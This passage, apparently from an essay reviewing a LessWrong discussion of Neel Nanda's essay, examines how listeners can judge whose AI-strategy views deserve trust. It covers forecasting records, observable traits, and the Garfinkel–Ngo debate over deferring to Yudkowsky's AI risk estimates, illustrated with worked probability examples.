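One commenter agreed with the claim in the essay's title but thought it added little, because a researcher's authority is probably the best guide most people have. The commenter argued that even other researchers probably can't reliably tell who is good at strategy. People who decide that everyone is less worth listening to than they had thought will still listen to the same people, but they should be less confident in what they believe.

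That conclusion depends on trusting everyone less by the same amount. Nanda's argument gives more reason to discount people whose only credential is their research than people with a record of good predictions, so a listener who knows someone with such a record should change whom they listen to. Many listeners don't know anyone like that, and the commenter's point holds for them.

Suppose a listener gives a prediction a 10 per cent chance and then hears a respected researcher endorse it. If the researcher is nine times as likely to endorse a true prediction of this kind as a false one, the listener should move to 50 per cent, but if the ratio is only three, the listener should move to 25 per cent. In the second case, the listener should still think the prediction is probably wrong, even though the researcher may be the best source available.

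## How to tell whose strategic judgement is good

Nanda tells readers to ask what evidence they have that a person is good at strategy. The LessWrong moderator who curated the essay asked how anyone evaluates a strategic take. The moderator pointed out that many people who have shown some strategic skill also have an agenda. Someone campaigning for a treaty has a reason to call it achievable whatever they privately think, so their public statements are a poor guide to their judgement, even if they are very good at strategy.

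Asked how to tell whose strategic judgement is good, Nanda said he had no great answer. He looks for people who have made non-trivial predictions that came true, and for people with coherent models of the world whose predictions seem right to him. He called the second sign fuzzier and said it produces a lot more false positives. He gives particular credit to people who held positions in fields he knows well that he once thought wrong or ridiculous but later accepted. His examples were Buck of Redwood Research and Chris Olah.

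Nanda didn't agree with these people at first, so he can't have credited them merely for agreeing with him. But it is easy to remember the colleague who turned out to be right and forget several who said equally strange things and were wrong. The field he mentioned was interpretability, so he may also be crediting them partly for their research takes.

### Forecasts, early ideas and influence

The AI policy commenter who had praised Fukuyama and Scott expected many LessWrong readers to judge strategists by their forecasts. A forecasting record is a fairly close measure of strategic judgement, because a strategic take is largely a claim about what will happen. But as the commenter acknowledged, feedback is slow, so there are few outcomes to judge anyone by.

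Suppose one person gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 60 per cent. Over ten questions, the worse forecaster will do at least as well as the better one about 40 per cent of the time. Over 100 questions this falls to about 8 per cent, but few people are likely to have made 100 checkable predictions about AI strategy. Even a long record on short-range questions may not help much in predicting who will be right about the largest ones, as the forecasting tournament suggested.

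The commenter preferred people associated with a major idea in governance or technical safety, often because they had noticed something missing years before it mattered. Nanda thought this was just an unusually important kind of forecasting success. The commenter agreed, but said that the usual measures don't capture it. One of these is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). It only rates forecasts on questions somebody has already thought of, so it misses the harder work of thinking of the question, which a person who spots a missing idea has done.

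Early ideas that later became important are a less reliable sign of good strategic judgement than they seem in hindsight. People remember these ideas and forget the rest, and an idea can become important because its inventor promoted it well.

The commenter also looked for political influence, such as a senior government post or a role in American export controls. Nanda objected that influence seemed a very different skill, since many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways. The commenter replied that they meant influence over policy, and that an adviser needs strategic skill more than a politician does. Getting a policy adopted shows some understanding of who holds power and what will persuade them, but the policy may still be a bad idea, and finding that out may take as long as answering any other strategic question.

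Another commenter cited Nassim Taleb's view that people who decide well under uncertainty must have "skin in the game", meaning they stand to lose if they are wrong. That standard would favour the players whose statements the moderator distrusted. People with a stake have a reason to get the answer right, but they may also have a reason not to share it.

### Signs a listener can observe now

The AI policy commenter listed traits that seemed common among the best strategic thinkers they knew. One was an understanding of power. Someone who could read the leaked Signal chat about Yemen and immediately write two pages on the likely power relations among its participants probably had some of it. Others were splitting the future into distinct scenarios and working out how each actor would behave, knowing when to go into detail, and reading widely outside the field. The commenter also valued being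 willing to go on when everyone else thinks you are wrong.

Nanda found the list reasonable and thought interpretability trains two or three of these traits, including scenario-based thinking and moving between detail and the larger picture. A listener can look for the traits without waiting ten years. But the commenter drew the list from people they already considered good, so it is only as reliable as that first judgement. Cranks also share one of the traits, persisting when everyone else thinks they are wrong.

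Buck, the commenter who argued that prominence improves a researcher's views, suggested asking people whether they try hard to have good strategic takes. Many will openly say they don't, and a listener can then avoid relying on half-formed opinions that the speaker never expected anyone to take very seriously. The question is good for ruling people out but much less useful for choosing among those who say yes. Nanda would say yes himself, and he warns readers not to assume that he succeeds.

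The commenter who doubted that the essay added much proposed another sign, the ability to explain things clearly to a lay audience. The AI policy commenter valued a similar skill, such as being able to tell politicians who have never heard of a GPU (the kind of chip that AI runs on) why computing power is a useful lever for governing AI. A clear explanation lets listeners check the steps of an argument. However, Nanda warns that the field has many superficially compelling but simplistic models, and these are usually easier to explain than good ones.

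Research skill can help people judge others' strategic judgement, though Nanda's essay doesn't mention this. Buck pointed out that people who know a field well can better assess how much others know about it. Someone who knows machine learning can sometimes tell whether a confident speaker understands it. Good strategic judgement requires enough technical knowledge to avoid deep confusion, so this helps rule some people out. But an interpretability researcher has no similar advantage in judging whether someone understands Congress.

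### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

Several of these signs conflicted in the case of Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022. He had done more than almost anyone to develop the arguments for AI risk, and he had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, worried that this was frightening people, especially newcomers, mainly because of who had said it. He advised them to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was in the low to middle single digits per cent.

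Two of Garfinkel's examples were fairly clear misses. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently believed his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Other examples were more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power writing a program that would improve itself and soon transform the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had emphasised more, though Hanson had also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, and had later relied too heavily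 on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI would behave. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The examples therefore can't establish how often Yudkowsky was right, but they show that he had more than once been very confident, and wrong, about a technology that was supposed to transform the world soon.

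Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that the advice went much too far. He agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people without a similar list of mistakes had never made any big claims. He proposed correcting for the overconfidence and still giving the corrected view a lot of weight. He thought deference was useful mainly for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less for choosing exact probabilities.

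Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually innovative without giving unusually reliable probabilities. He said the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is impressive if the community's members examined the arguments independently, but not if they were following him, as *The problem of graceful deference* suggests many were. Another commenter cited Nate Soares as support, since he had entered the field much later and reached similar conclusions. Somebody replied that a person who disagreed with Yudkowsky would be unlikely to get Soares's job as executive director of the institute Yudkowsky had helped found.

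### How much overconfidence matters

Ngo illustrated his position with a grant whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's claims are right. In his example, Yudkowsky gives the claims a 90 per cent chance of being right and Ngo gives them 10 per cent. A funder who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be could halve his estimate to 45 per cent, then average it with Ngo's, giving Yudkowsky's 30 per cent of the weight and Ngo's 70 per cent. This produces an estimate of about 20 per cent, so the grant looks twice as valuable as it would on Ngo's view alone. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in this kind of grantmaking.

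Another commenter thought the differences could be far larger. According to second-hand reports, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in the long run only if AI doesn't end it anyway, so if that figure is right, such work keeps only a ten-thousandth of its value. If the chance of doom is below 50 per cent, the work keeps more than half.

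Partial deference removes most of this gap. If a funder gives 30 per cent weight to the 99.99 per cent estimate and 70 per cent weight to an estimate of 50 per cent, the combined chance that humanity survives AI is 35 per cent. The pandemic work is then worth 30 per cent less than it would be at 50 per cent. Whether Yudkowsky's figure is 99 or 99.99 per cent hardly matters to this funder. The weight given to his estimate matters more, and Garfinkel wanted people to reconsider that weight.

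Correcting for overconfidence is also hard. Halving a probability of 99 per cent gives 49.5 per cent, but halving the odds, from 99 to 1 down to 49.5 to 1, gives 98 per cent. A listener would need many of Yudkowsky's past probabilities and their outcomes to know which correction is closer, and strategists tend to lack a good record of that kind.

A few weeks later, Ngo (2022) proposed judging people's views by how useful their advice is, in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He argued that someone who refuses to believe extreme claims will usually be right, but may miss the rare extreme claim that matters more than all the others. He would therefore give more credit for predictions that were novel and roughly right than for precise probabilities.

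Ngo illustrates why advice matters with a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks the student will probably get in and regret going. Another thinks the student has almost no chance but would love it there. Both would advise against putting much effort into applying. But if the student separately averages the advisers' estimates of the chance of getting in and of how good going would be, applying looks like a medium chance of a medium-good result. A listener who asks strategists only for probabilities can make the same mistake.

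But Ngo acknowledged that advice is even harder to score than predictions. A person who gets advice about a dozen possible careers will probably try only one, while all of the adviser's predictions about those careers may eventually prove right or wrong. Ngo expected that people would often have to use predictions as a stand-in for the quality of advice. The listener then has the same short record as before, but a better idea of what to look for in it.

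Garfinkel later acknowledged that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against the reasons to trust him, which were his long study of the subject and his role in developing the arguments. This left Garfinkel's central claim under-supported, and he thought he should have defended it properly or offered the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen the examples. He had read old papers, posts and mailing lists, formed an impression, and picked the cases that came to mind first. He would have added caveats to the example about coherence arguments or dropped it.

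Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected a comparison between the nanotechnology forecast and a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had helped found an organisation and spent years of his life on the danger. Garfinkel would generally defer somewhat more to pioneers, but warned that a person can be early to an idea simply by being too confident before the evidence is in.

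He also argued that Yudkowsky's influence was no reason to defer to him. Yudkowsky's judgement would deserve as much trust as it does now if he had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads. The same reasoning counts against treating political influence as a sign of good strategy, unless the influence depended on a correct prediction.

Garfinkel's standard seems better for estimating how likely a catastrophe is, and Ngo's for deciding which dangers to investigate. Nanda's two main signs aren't enough to choose between these standards, because Yudkowsky had an elaborate model of the world and had made many non-trivial predictions, some of them badly wrong.

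### When the listener can't judge

If informed people can't agree about someone whose writings go back more than twenty years, a lay person has little hope of ranking strategists without help. This strengthens the objection that a researcher's authority is the best guide most people will get. But a lay person who starts by asking a researcher can still do more than accept the answer.

A listener can check some of the weak signs just by asking, and combining them can give stronger evidence. In the invented field of 1,000 people, 40 of the 220 strong researchers were good strategists, or 18 per cent. Suppose a listener asks all 220 whether they try hard to have strategic views, and 4 of the 40 good strategists and 90 of the other 180 say no. That leaves 126 people, of whom 36, or 29 per cent, are good strategists. If those 36 are three times as likely as the other 90 to have made a surprising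 prediction that came true, someone in the group who has made one has about a 55 per cent chance of being a good strategist. Combining the signs would help less if talkative people tended to show both whether or not they were good strategists.

A lay person can also use a researcher's knowledge to find someone else whose strategic judgement is good. Nanda's test of people he once thought ridiculous requires expertise, but anyone can ask a researcher to name someone who was right about something the researcher had dismissed. The researcher will still name someone from their own circle, but that person is less likely to be someone who has always agreed with them.

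A plan is sometimes easier to judge than the person recommending it. One commenter on Nanda's essay argued that a good strategy should withstand a lot of variation. A student who hears that AGI will arrive in three years can ask whether the suggested career would still make sense if AGI took fifteen. If it would, the student doesn't need to know how good the speaker's forecasts are.

Another commenter wanted the field to do more of this work by finding a systematic way to identify good strategists, recruiting outside the usual circles and training people mainly in strategy. That could spare lay people much of the effort, but whoever selected the strategists would have to rely on the same imperfect signs.
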